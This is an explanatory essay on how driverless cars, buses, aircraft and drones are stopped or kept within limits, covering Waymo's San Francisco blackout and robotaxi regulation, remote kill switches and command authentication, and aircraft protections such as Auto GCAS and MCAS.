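On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sent a request for a remote worker to confirm that it could go, and waited at the junction for an answer.

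This caused few problems for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests began to far exceed their usual volume, and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

Requests to remote staff can back up quickly. Staff who can answer 60 requests a minute, for example, keep up when 50 arrive each minute. If requests double to 100 a minute, the queue grows by 40 every minute, and after ten minutes 400 cars are waiting. A car that joins then waits almost 7 minutes. Even if requests fall back to 50 a minute, the staff reduce the backlog by only 10 a minute and need another 40 minutes to clear it.

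These numbers are invented but not wildly unrealistic, though a real queue can't grow larger than the fleet, since a waiting car makes no new requests. Waymo told a city hearing in March that it had about 70 remote assistants, according to The Voice of San Francisco. If all 70 were on duty, they could handle 700 requests in ten minutes at one minute each, or 350 at two minutes each.

The order in which staff answer the cars' requests also matters. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. If ten are stopped in a line, answering the nine at the back doesn't help until the first one moves. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith suspects that companies generally have poor systems for sorting requests when there are too many, and that this can cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone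 would.

The blackout was in effect a common-cause failure. Remote assistance works with few staff because cars normally need help at different times. A power cut leaves hundreds needing help at once and may also take out the mobile network that connects them to remote staff. If the network fails, the staff can't help any of them, and each car has to find a suitable place to stop on its own.

### Counting the stoppages

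The commission counts a "stoppage event" whenever a car stops for at least two minutes and cannot proceed without outside help. In its January filing, Waymo reported 1,593 of these between noon and 11 pm, among 829 cars that entered the affected area. Over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Some of the stops were unrelated to dark signals, and Waymo says it cannot always tell without an expert review whether a stopped car truly needed help. The count of 1,593 is therefore a poor measure of how much traffic Waymo blocked. It also counts events rather than cars, although SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

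SFCTA's account of the hearing gives more detail about the harm. Workers had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. At least three cars hindered the emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout. The city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo's representative had told the commission in January that stalled cars obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances". That may be accurate, but it doesn't indicate how serious the obstructions were.

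Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software fault in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars got into difficulty. Waymo said at the hearing that it had wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and it apologised for its poor communication with the city.

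The software design also seems partly to blame. A car that waits at a junction for permission has stopped in a poor place. SAE J3016, the standard that defines levels of driving automation, sets no minimum quality for a minimal risk condition, and Smith has argued for years that it should. In his view, a car that pauses in live traffic where a human wouldn't may be better described as level 3, which relies on a human to step in, than as level 4, which means the car can handle its own failures.

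Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in confirmation requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer of them. This should shorten the queue, but cars will also cross more dark junctions without confirmation, so the company needs to show that reducing stoppages doesn't cause more collisions.

### The Fourth of July

The next big test came on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people went to San Francisco's waterfront for fireworks. Dozens of Waymo's cars got stuck in the traffic afterwards. Some ran out of power and had to wait for a tow, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026), which reported no injuries. Tow trucks got stuck in the same jam, and CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* reports that some removals took three to four hours. A flat battery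 makes a category 2 stop worse than a category 1 stop, because the car can't move even when its way is clear.

It is hard to say how much of the gridlock was Waymo's fault. Uber sent the city a letter blaming Waymo for key obstructions, but Uber is a competitor, and *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) lists several other causes, including the large number of private cars.

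Four days later the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration wrote to every developer of driverless systems. NHTSA (2026) described a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles entering active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, or failing to respond to flares, smoke and cones. It rejected the defence that such scenes are rare "edge cases". The letter set no deadline for a fix, but the agency said it would schedule meetings with developers by the end of July to hear their solutions, and would use its enforcement powers against those that left significant safety problems unaddressed.

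In mid-July, San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, asked California to require four things of robotaxi companies:

1. Keep disabled vehicles from blocking travel lanes.
2. Change routes and service in real time during an emergency.
3. Share live operating data with city officials.
4. Show by testing that their vehicles can handle large public events.

The mayor can't impose these himself, because the state regulates robotaxis. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) notes that he had championed the technology until then.

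### What the new rules require

Texas has required commercial operators to hold a state authorisation since 28 May 2026. According to Texas DMV (2026), an applicant must certify, among other things, that each vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition if its system fails, and that the state police have the company's plan for dealing with emergency crews. The company certifies this itself, and the minimal risk requirement applies to each vehicle separately, so every car stuck in San Francisco in December might have met it.

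California's rules are more specific. Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to answer a dedicated emergency hotline within 30 seconds, provide two-way communication in each vehicle and keep their cars out of areas that emergency services close off. GrowSF's *Kevin Mullin Proposes Federal Robotaxi Rules* (2026) compares these rules with a bill that Representative Kevin Mullin announced on 28 July. The bill would set similar rules nationally and give companies two minutes to comply with a request to close off an area.

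Another California law, SB 1246, will take effect on 1 July 2028. It penalises companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes during an emergency, according to Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*. Companies will also have to provide technicians who can help on the spot, and will have to tell local authorities where their vehicles are during a system-wide failure. The bill sent to the governor also required companies to ensure someone could disable a vehicle, by hand or remotely, at a first responder's request, according to Senator Cortese's office's *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*. The 30-minute threshold seems generous to the companies, since even a ten-minute delay can be fatal to someone in cardiac arrest.

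### Should operators have to pass an emergency test?

Koopman argues that a regulator who sees a fleet mishandle a blackout should demand proof that it could handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to NHTSA, wants federal rules that guarantee backup remote staff in a catastrophe. In a story that the Cyprus Mail carried, both said companies should need extra permits once their fleets pass a certain size. Fleet size matters because stopped cars queue for help, and although a few staff can clear ten of them, 800 can close a district.

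Waymo argued in January that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that needed new rules, because it had already identified improvements. After the July gridlock, a spokesperson pointed to events that had gone well, including World Cup matches. The improvements may be real, but the gridlock suggests that fixing the problems exposed by one emergency doesn't prepare a fleet for the next.

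The operators' best argument is their crash record. Waymo told the March hearing that in San Francisco its cars have 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers do. A similar comparison by Kusano and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, found about 85% fewer such crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, though the number of serious crashes was small. Land Line reported that Waymo was involved in 536 of the 572 automated-vehicle crashes California had recorded in 2026 by 19 November. That is consistent with these findings, because the count doesn't adjust for distance driven or who caused the crash, and Waymo runs by far the largest driverless fleet in the state.

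If those results are roughly right, rules that took the cars off the road would probably cause more injuries than they prevented. But crash rates don't include harm to patients whose ambulances are delayed. They are also averages over ordinary driving, and the eleven hours of the December outage make up only about 0.1% of a year, so a fleet could have an excellent average and still fail badly in every outage.

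Badly designed rules are a fair worry too. An early draft of SB 1246 required at least one remote worker for every three vehicles, and Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that this ignored how often the vehicles request help. The rule would have required about 276 workers for the 829 cars in the blackout area, far too many on a normal day if the cars rarely need help, and possibly too few if they all request it at once.

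A test would avoid that problem. The regulator could specify an emergency, such as a blackout across a third of the city with the mobile network down. The company would then have to show, by simulation and a drill with real cars, how many cars would be blocking a lane after ten minutes and how long it would take to clear them. The company could meet the target by hiring staff, improving the software or suspending service sooner. Ordinary service could continue in the meantime, so the public would keep most of the benefit of the cars' crash record. Requiring such a test seems well justified, at least for a fleet large enough to block a city's ambulances.

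## Who can stop a vehicle from outside, and what can go wrong?

A company that suspends its service in a blackout must be able to stop or redirect its driverless cars. Other people may be able to do this too. The term "kill switch" covers at least four powers over a vehicle, and people who argue about it often mean different ones.

| Power | Who holds it | What they send | What the vehicle does |
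|---|---|---|---|
| Remote stop | The company's remote operator | A stop command to one vehicle | Performs its minimal risk manoeuvre |
| Order to keep out of an area | Emergency officials, acting through the company | A location and a duration, which the company passes on to its fleet | Leaves or avoids the area and keeps driving |
| Disabling by software | The manufacturer, or anyone who takes over its software link | An update, or a command to the vehicle's power system | Loses power or refuses to start |
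| Control at the scene | Police or firefighters | A spoken request to the remote operator, or direct use of the vehicle's override | Stays put or moves as they direct |

No external stop mechanism can replace the safety layer on board. If a remote operator takes two seconds to notice a hazard and the command takes another half a second to arrive, a car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 37.5 metres before it begins to respond. A remote stop is more useful for problems that develop slowly, such as a flood further along the route.

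### Stopping when the signal stops

If the radio link fails before the operator presses the stop button, the command never arrives and the vehicle drives on. Engineers can avoid this with a radio version of the train driver's dead-man's handle, which stops the train when the driver lets go. The operator's equipment sends a short "continue" message several times a second, and each message restarts a timer in the vehicle. If the timer runs out, the vehicle stops. The drawback is that anyone with a radio jammer can also stop the vehicle.

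Radio links also lose messages by chance, so designers must decide how many successive losses the vehicle should tolerate. Suppose the equipment sends r messages a second, each with a probability p of getting lost, and the vehicle stops after k losses in a row. A run of losses begins when a lost message follows one that arrived, which has probability (1 − p)p. The next k − 1 messages must also fail, so the average time between false stops is about

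1 ÷ [r(1 − p)pᵏ] seconds.

If a vehicle receives ten messages a second, loses 1% of them and stops after three losses in a row, it will make about one false stop for every 28 hours of driving. A fleet of 1,000 such vehicles would make about 36 an hour. Waiting for five losses in a row makes false stops 10,000 times rarer, and a vehicle moving at 15 metres per second travels only 3 metres further before it reacts.

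That looks like an excellent bargain, but the formula assumes that each loss is independent of the one before. In practice a building can block the signal for as long as the vehicle takes to pass it. Suppose the link still loses 1% of messages overall, but after each loss the next message has a 50% chance of getting lost too:

| Losses before stopping | Distance travelled since the last message | Driving time between false stops, independent losses | Driving time between false stops, losses in bursts |
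|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 m | 28 hours | 80 seconds |
| 4 | 6 m | 117 days | 160 seconds |
| 5 | 7.5 m | 32 years | 320 seconds |

When signal losses come in bursts, waiting for five losses instead of three before stopping reduces false stops only by a factor of four. To get through a two-second gap in coverage, the vehicle would have to tolerate about 20 losses and travel 30 metres without a signal.

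Whether 30 metres is acceptable depends on who is driving. If a person is steering the vehicle over the link, then for those 30 metres nobody is steering, and the vehicle should start to stop much sooner. A car that drives itself can still see the road and brake for obstacles, so it can reasonably carry on for a minute or more while it looks for a good place to stop. (Many uncrewed aircraft can likewise carry on without a link, for instance by circling, returning home or flying to a preset landing place.)

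### When the whole network fails

If a mobile network goes down, every vehicle that depends on it loses its signal at the same moment. In a fleet of 800 cars with a five-message timer, every car would begin to stop within about half a second, wherever it was. During San Francisco's blackout, a few hundred stationary cars caused a lot of trouble even though they hadn't all stopped at once.

A longer timer only delays this unless it outlasts the outage. A second network helps more. If each network independently lost 1% of messages, only one message in 10,000 would be lost on both. But two networks whose masts draw power from the same substation can fail together, which is another common-cause failure.

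When a car loses its link, it seems better for it to drive to a suitable parking place from a list stored on board than to stop in the road. The company would have to spread the cars out, or they would all head for the same car park.

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires some of this planning. A company that wants to operate driverless cars must certify that it monitors them continuously, using a redundant communications network. It must also describe what the car can do if the link fails or deteriorates, and how staff will deal with a car that has reached a minimal risk condition. The company decides much of this itself, so the rule's value depends on how critically officials read the answers.

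### California's emergency orders

California's emergency rules of July 2026 let a dispatcher, police officer or firefighter send an autonomous vehicle company an "emergency geofencing message". Under the statute, which FindLaw reproduces, the message identifies a place by street address, junction or coordinates, and gives an initial duration that the official can extend. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

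The two minutes are for issuing the direction, not for clearing the area. A car travelling at 11 metres per second (25 miles an hour) covers about 1.3 kilometres in that time, so it could be well outside the area when the official sends the message and in the middle of it when its instructions arrive. A car already inside may have to get out through traffic caused by the emergency.

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) states the duty more strongly. It says cars inside the zone must exit, and warns that violations may lead to a company's permit being restricted or suspended. The formal definition of an "avoidance area" is narrower. California DMV rewrote it to match the duty to issue a direction after commenters objected that a draft went beyond the statute.

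Officials also need to reach somebody who can control a particular car. The company must keep its 30-second emergency hotline open whenever its cars are on public roads. The two-way voice device in each car must also connect a nearby official to a remote operator within 30 seconds. The operator must be able to immobilise the car, move it as the official directs or let the official move it. If the car has an override that lets somebody at the scene move it, the company must give police and firefighters access to the override in an emergency and train them to use it.

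The statute exempts heavy commercial trucks from the voice-device and override requirements, but not from the telephone and geofencing rules. The voice-device requirement may also face a legal challenge, because the federal government regulates vehicle design. Inside Global Tech warns that federal authority could pre-empt this part of California's rules.

The statute doesn't say which instruction takes priority when two conflict. Suppose every car on a street receives a geofencing message to leave while a firefighter is trying to keep one of them still because someone is trapped beneath it. The firefighter's instruction should take priority, since Cruise's car did the most harm by moving when it should have stayed still. More generally, an order to leave should change the car's destination without loosening its control envelope. A car that can't leave safely should stay put and report that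 to the remote operator.

### The Norwegian bus test

Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, wanted to know what a manufacturer could do to a bus after selling it. In 2025 it took two electric buses inside a mountain, where no outside signals could reach them. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch manufacturer VDL.

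Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the Yutong bus could receive software updates over the mobile network through a Romanian SIM card. The same connection gave the manufacturer access to the system that controls the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or make it inoperable. The VDL bus didn't have this weakness because it couldn't receive updates over the air. The bus's cameras, another worry, had no internet connection.

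Yutong called remote control "technically impossible", according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. The company said it sends updates only with the operator's approval, and that they affect comfort, displays and diagnostics but not vehicle control. According to EVMagz, Yutong also said that nobody can manipulate the steering, brakes or acceleration through software connections.

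Yutong's and Ruter's accounts conflict less than they seem to. Yutong mainly denies that it can drive the bus remotely, while Ruter found that Yutong had access to the bus's power supply. Cutting the power would stop the bus even if nobody could steer it remotely. Ruter described how someone could stop a bus this way but did not report doing so. Its finding therefore shows that Yutong had access, but not that it ever planned to misuse it. electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses* (2025) adds that the connection was not well concealed, although one would expect a deliberate back door to be hidden.

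Experts also found vulnerabilities in a Chinese software-update platform that Yutong uses, and the platform's provider has since fixed them. An intruder who took over such a platform might reach many operators' buses at once, whatever the manufacturer's intentions. If a command cut all power to a moving bus, the result could resemble the uncontrolled category 0 stop, unless the brakes and steering had their own power supply.

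Ruter chose to restrict the connection instead of cutting it. The Yutong bus has only one route from the outside world to its critical functions, which makes it easy to isolate. Ruter said it was adding firewalls and a way to delay incoming signals so that it can inspect updates before they reach the bus. This compromise is sensible because cutting the connection would also block security fixes. Ruter expects later buses, with more closely connected systems, to be harder to protect.

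### The American "kill switch" law

The US law that critics call a kill-switch mandate concerns drunk human drivers, and it doesn't require any of the four powers in the table. Section 24220 of the 2021 infrastructure law orders the government to write a safety standard for new passenger vehicles. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026) quotes the definition of the equipment, which must passively detect that the driver may be impaired, or has a blood alcohol level at or above the legal limit, and then "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation". "Passively" means the driver doesn't have to do anything, such as blow into a tube.

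The definition doesn't mention a radio link, a remote command or police access. The equipment would be closer to a safety layer around a human driver, with the decision made on board. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, has claimed that the law would let cars "be controlled by the government", according to The Independent's *Federal law would stop the cars of drunk or impaired drivers*. Chris Swonger, head of a distillers' trade association, replied that there is "no switch" and no sharing of data. He is right that the definition requires neither, but it doesn't prohibit a data connection, and NHTSA lists cybersecurity and privacy among the issues it still has to resolve.

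Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, makes the better objection that a car acting entirely on its own could still be wrong. In his example, a mother swerves in a snowstorm to avoid a pet, and her car then classifies her as impaired and shuts down.

The arithmetic supports his concern. Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year, and NHTSA cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020, or roughly one trip in 1,800. A detector that was right 99.9% of the time about drunk and sober drivers alike would catch almost all the drunk drivers, but it would also flag about 227 million sober trips a year, so nearly two out of three drivers it flagged would be sober. (NHTSA estimates "millions to tens of millions" of errors at this accuracy without showing its working, which seems too low if the rate applies to every trip.) Even one false alarm in 10,000 trips,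 a rate that a carmakers' association used as an example, would affect about 62,000 trips a day.

The case for the technology is also strong. In 2023, 12,429 people died in US crashes involving a driver over the alcohol limit, and NHTSA expects mature equipment to improve road safety dramatically. But the agency knows of no equipment that comes close to 99.9% accuracy, and no production car can passively measure whether a driver is over the limit.

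Detecting a drunk driver and deciding how the car should respond are separate problems. If the car hasn't moved yet, the system can keep it from moving. NHTSA warns that stopping a moving car in its lane could cause serious harm. A car without automated driving may have no safe way to pull over by itself, and a driver detected as drunk can't be relied on to help.

The law called for a final standard by November 2024, with a possible extension of up to three years. NHTSA asked for public comments in January 2024 and received more than 3,000. In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against removing the law's funding. NHTSA's report the next month gave no date for a rule. McGreevy (2026), in *Joe Biden mandated all new vehicles come installed with a 'kill switch.'*, reported that in July Representative Scott Perry was promoting a bill to repeal the mandate. On 24 October,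 Fix (2026), in *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE*, noted that NHTSA still had not issued regulations. The law therefore does not yet require carmakers to install anything.

### Protecting the power to stop

Vehicles need to authenticate commands, because otherwise anyone who can imitate a stop command can stop them. The sender uses a secret key to calculate a code from each message, and the vehicle rejects any message whose code doesn't match. Each message also needs a counter or a time stamp. Without one, an attacker could record a stop command and send it again later, or replay old "continue" messages to keep a vehicle moving after its operator had gone silent. Each vehicle should have its own key, so that someone who extracts the key from one vehicle can't use it to control the rest of the fleet.

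California requires companies to certify that their cars meet suitable industry standards for resisting false control commands. But its statute does not specify how companies should check that a geofencing message comes from an official. A forged message could clear a district of robotaxis, and a slow check could use up much of the two minutes. Registering officials in advance would help, and the statute allows time for this by giving companies 30 business days to set up the arrangement with an official who wants to use it.

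Keys can leak and staff can make mistakes, so there should also be limits on what each command can do. If a remote operator can only request a minimal risk manoeuvre, an intruder who steals the operator's password can stop a car but can't steer it into a crowd. A command to stop hundreds of cars could require a second person's approval, although that would delay the stop in a real emergency.

A manufacturer's disabling command should normally wait until the vehicle has parked, and then prevent it from starting again. Remote operators also need a faster option, since someone may be under the wheels, but it should still bring the vehicle to a controlled stop.

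Investigators need a record of who sent each command, when the vehicle received it and how the vehicle responded. The data recorder California requires isn't enough, because it stores sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision and would hold nothing about a wrongful stop that didn't cause one. Companies must keep this data for three years and separately report when their vehicles become immobilised. Because Cruise filed a false report about its own crash, it would be wise to keep a second copy of the command log where the company cannot edit it.

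## How are aircraft kept within limits when they cannot stop?

A driverless car can stop when its automation fails, even if it stops in a bad place. An aircraft whose automation fails at 10,000 metres cannot stop, and slowing down makes matters worse because the wings need fast-moving air to hold it up. The nearest thing it has to a safe state is continued controlled flight, which lasts only as long as the fuel, followed by a landing.

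An aircraft's backup controller therefore has to work for much longer than a car's. If a backup fails at random once in 100,000 hours, a car that needs it for a 10-second stop has about a 1 in 36 million chance of losing it before stopping. For an airliner three hours from the nearest airport, the chance is about 1 in 33,000. The backup must also cope with whatever weather it meets, then land the aircraft or hand control to someone who can.

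Some light aircraft already carry a backup that can land them without a pilot. Garmin's Autoland, which US regulators first approved in 2020, takes over if the pilot collapses and a passenger presses a button. It picks an airport, flies there, lands and brakes to a halt on the runway. The button acts as a kill switch for the flight, but stopping the aircraft this way takes much longer than stopping a robotaxi.

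### Limits built into an airliner

Most aircraft protection systems only keep the aircraft flyable and do not try to land it. In an Airbus A320, the pilot's sidestick sends signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. In normal operation, the computers will not bank the aircraft beyond 67 degrees or pitch the nose more than 30 degrees above the horizon or 15 degrees below it. With the flaps retracted, they also limit the load on the wings to 2.5 times the aircraft's weight, or 2.5 g.

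Some of these limits are linked. In a level turn at a bank angle φ, only part of the wings' lift points upwards, so the total lift must be

n = 1 ÷ cos φ

times the aircraft's weight. At 67 degrees, n is about 2.56, so a steeper level turn would overload the wings. The stalling speed, below which the wings can no longer produce enough lift, rises with the square root of n, so in that turn it is about 1.6 times its usual value.

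The most important limit is on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls. When an A320 pilot pulls the stick all the way back to avoid a hill, the computers increase the angle only to the programmed safe maximum. The Boeing 777's controls instead get heavier near the limits, but a pilot can exceed them by using more force.

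Both approaches depend on sensors. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed probes on Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 crossing the Atlantic. Without reliable airspeed data, the flight computers disconnected the autopilot and withdrew the stall protection. With that protection gone, the pilots held the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died.

Another A330, Qantas flight 72, had the opposite problem a year earlier, when one of its three air data units sent false spikes in the angle of attack. The flight computers ignored each spike for 1.2 seconds, but they accepted as real a second spike that arrived just as that period ended. They twice pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that wasn't happening, and more than 100 people were injured. A protection system has to guard against both failures, but making it quicker to withdraw or slower to act reduces the risk of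 a false intervention and increases the risk that it won't act when needed.

### Pulling up at the last moment

Envelope protection keeps an aircraft flyable but doesn't prevent a pilot from flying it into a mountain. Fighter pilots are especially at risk because hard turns can drain the blood from their heads and make them pass out. Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), an article for the US Air Force Research Laboratory.

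The laboratory, NASA and Lockheed Martin developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to prevent these crashes. It repeats this cycle throughout a flight:

1. It works out the aircraft's position, speed and attitude.
2. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery started now.
3. It compares that path with a stored map of the terrain, plus a margin.
4. If the path is about to touch the terrain, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g.
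5. Once the aircraft is clear, it returns control to the pilot.

The prediction in step 2 is the check a Simplex monitor makes, and the human pilot is the unverified component. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* adds that the pilot can override the system but doesn't have to act for it to work.

A simple model shows how late the takeover can be. If the aircraft dives at an angle γ and pulls up at n g with constant speed v, it loses a height of

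Δh = (v²/g) × ln[(n − cos γ) ÷ (n − 1)]

before it levels out. For a 45-degree dive over flat ground, this gives:

| Situation | Height needed to recover |
|---|---|
| 250 m/s, upright, 5 g pull | 450 m |
| Same, but the aircraft first needs 1.5 seconds to roll upright | 715 m |
| 250 m/s, upright, only a 3 g pull | 870 m |
| 335 m/s, upright, 5 g pull | 810 m |

The real system uses a far more detailed model, but the table shows why it has to predict the whole manoeuvre. A fixed minimum height would be too low for some dives and much too high for others.

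In practice, the system waits to take over until an alert pilot would already have pulled up. In the first row, the aircraft is losing 177 metres of height every second, so a three-second margin would trigger the pull-up at about 980 metres. Fighter pilots deliberately dive below that height, and they would turn the system off if it kept interrupting their attacks. The developers therefore ranked their requirements: first do no harm, then do not impede the pilot, and only then avoid collisions.

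### How many pilots it has saved

The Air Force finished its main tests in 2010. Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights with no failures. By the rule of three, that would put the failure rate below about 0.18% per pull-up with 95% confidence, provided the tests resembled real emergencies.

In one of the real emergencies that followed, a student pilot in Arizona passed out during a hard turn. His F-16 was at 8,760 feet and doing 652 knots (335 metres per second) when the system began its recovery, according to Fighter Sweep, a military aviation blog. He came round during the pull-up and helped with it, and the aircraft had fully recovered less than 30 seconds after he lost control.

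Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the latest official count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved since September 2014. There are more pilots than aircraft because some F-16s have two seats. Lockheed Martin claims 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, and one of its executives repeated that figure when announcing that Israel would fit the system to its F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. Either count is strong evidence that the system works, since a pilot who is unconscious in a steep dive would otherwise have little chance of surviving.

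The laboratory also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes, assuming the equipment is working. After Taiwan lost an F-16V in January 2026, many people blamed the loss on the aircraft not yet having Auto GCAS. Huang Yang-te, a former F-16 instructor, warned against assuming this. He told NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼* (2026) that the system takes its data from the aircraft's mission computer, so it cannot act if that computer has failed. This is a common-cause failure, but it leaves the pilot no worse off than in an aircraft without the system.

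### Why light aircraft are harder

Light aircraft fly into the ground too, and many already have an autopilot that could perform a recovery. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored two studies of a NASA ground-collision avoidance system adapted for light aircraft, and their results look contradictory.

*Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle Autonomy* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system prevented a crash in 98.5% of more than 60,000 simulated scenarios. When tested on recorded tracks from more than 8,000 real flights, it would have intervened needlessly in over 30% of them, mostly around airports. Some of the false alarms came from ordinary training, such as touching down and taking off again without stopping, or practising emergency landings.

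LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, reported few nuisance activations in 53 test flights with a version of the same system. At a 30% rate, about 16 of those flights would have had one, which is more than a few, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The software versions and the kinds of flying may have differed. Hook and colleagues also had to reconstruct the aircraft's movements from radio broadcasts, and errors in the broadcast altitude caused at least some false alarms.

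A low false-alarm rate matters a lot here because real emergencies are so rare. LeClair and colleagues give a rate of 0.98 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours for this kind of flying. At that rate, the little over 3,000 hours of recorded flights in the other study would be expected to include about 0.03 fatal accidents of any kind. The system would have intervened needlessly in more than 2,400 flights. That is at least 80,000 disrupted flights per fatal accident prevented, even if the system could prevent every fatal accident.

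LeClair and colleagues want regulators to require that the collision-avoidance system be functionally independent of the autopilot, and argue that regulators could certify such a system with few changes to existing guidance. That seems plausible for the recovery itself. The nuisance problem needs more flight testing, especially at the small airports where light aircraft spend much of their time close to the ground.

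### MCAS

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), an automatic function on Boeing's 737 MAX, broke almost every rule behind Auto GCAS. The MAX's large engines sat further forward than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack was too high.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. Each activation could tilt the tail by up to 2.5 degrees in a little over nine seconds. Pilots could stop MCAS and reverse the movement with the switches on their control columns, but it started again five seconds later if the sensor still showed a high angle. The tail could tilt only about 5 degrees in that direction from its neutral position, so two activations without a correction could move it nearly to its limit.

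On 29 October 2018, the sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. The pilots countered MCAS more than twenty times before they lost control, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, a false sensor reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The crew cut the electric power to the tail, as Boeing had advised, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual wheel. When they switched the power back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died.

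Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted tail movement within seconds and stop it. The Lion Air crew repeatedly countered the movement but had no explanation for it, because Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

The repaired version of MCAS, which the FAA approved in November 2020, reads both sensors and switches itself off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once for each event, and it can never tilt the tail so far that the pilots can't overcome it by pulling on the column. Comparing two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong, but MCAS can switch off when they disagree because pilots can fly the MAX safely without it. A function that has to keep working after a sensor fails needs at least three sensors, so that it can reject a reading that disagrees with the other two.

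MCAS is the clearest reason to treat a safety function as a hazard in its own right. Without it, a faulty sensor would have given those crews false warnings and confused them for a few minutes, but the aircraft would not have kept diving.

### Cutting a drone's motors

Unlike an airliner, a small drone with nobody on board can be allowed to fall out of the sky. Most drones can store a geofence, a boundary they must not cross, but the fence usually runs in the autopilot, so a fault that sends the drone off course can also disable the fence.

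NASA's Safeguard is a separate device with its own processor and positioning system. It stores height limits, areas the drone must stay inside and areas it must stay out of. As the drone approaches a boundary, Safeguard first warns the autopilot, which can turn round or land. If the drone keeps going, Safeguard cuts power to the motors early enough for the drone to come down inside the boundary.

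The size of that buffer follows from school physics. A drone at height h takes √(2h/g) seconds to fall, during which it keeps moving forwards at its speed v. If the motors take a further τ seconds to stop, the buffer must be

B = v × (τ + √(2h/g)).

A drone flying at 20 metres per second at a height of 100 metres takes 4.5 seconds to fall and travels about 90 metres horizontally on the way down. A half-second delay before the fall begins adds 10 metres, for a total of about 100 metres.

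| Height | Buffer at 10 m/s | Buffer at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 30 m | 59 m |
| 100 m | 50 m | 100 m |
| 120 m | 54 m | 109 m |

In a field 400 metres square, a fixed 100-metre buffer would leave the drone only the central 200 metres square, a quarter of the area. Safeguard instead uses the drone's actual speed and direction, so a drone flying slowly along the fence may go much closer to it.

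The formula ignores air resistance, which normally shortens the distance a drone travels forwards as it falls, though a strong wind towards the fence can lengthen it. A real buffer must also allow for errors in the measured position. More importantly, the formula suits multi-rotor drones, which drop when their motors stop, whereas a drone with wings glides. If it travels ten metres forwards for each metre of height it loses, it could come down a kilometre away from 100 metres up, so the termination system must also force it into a spin or a spiral.

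Cutting the power is a category 0 stop and is acceptable only over empty ground. Without drag, the drone in the example would hit the ground at about 49 metres per second (109 miles an hour). A parachute softens the impact but makes the landing place harder to predict. If the drone descends at 5 metres per second in a wind of 8 metres per second, it drifts 160 metres, further than it would have travelled in free fall.

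### Learning to follow the centreline

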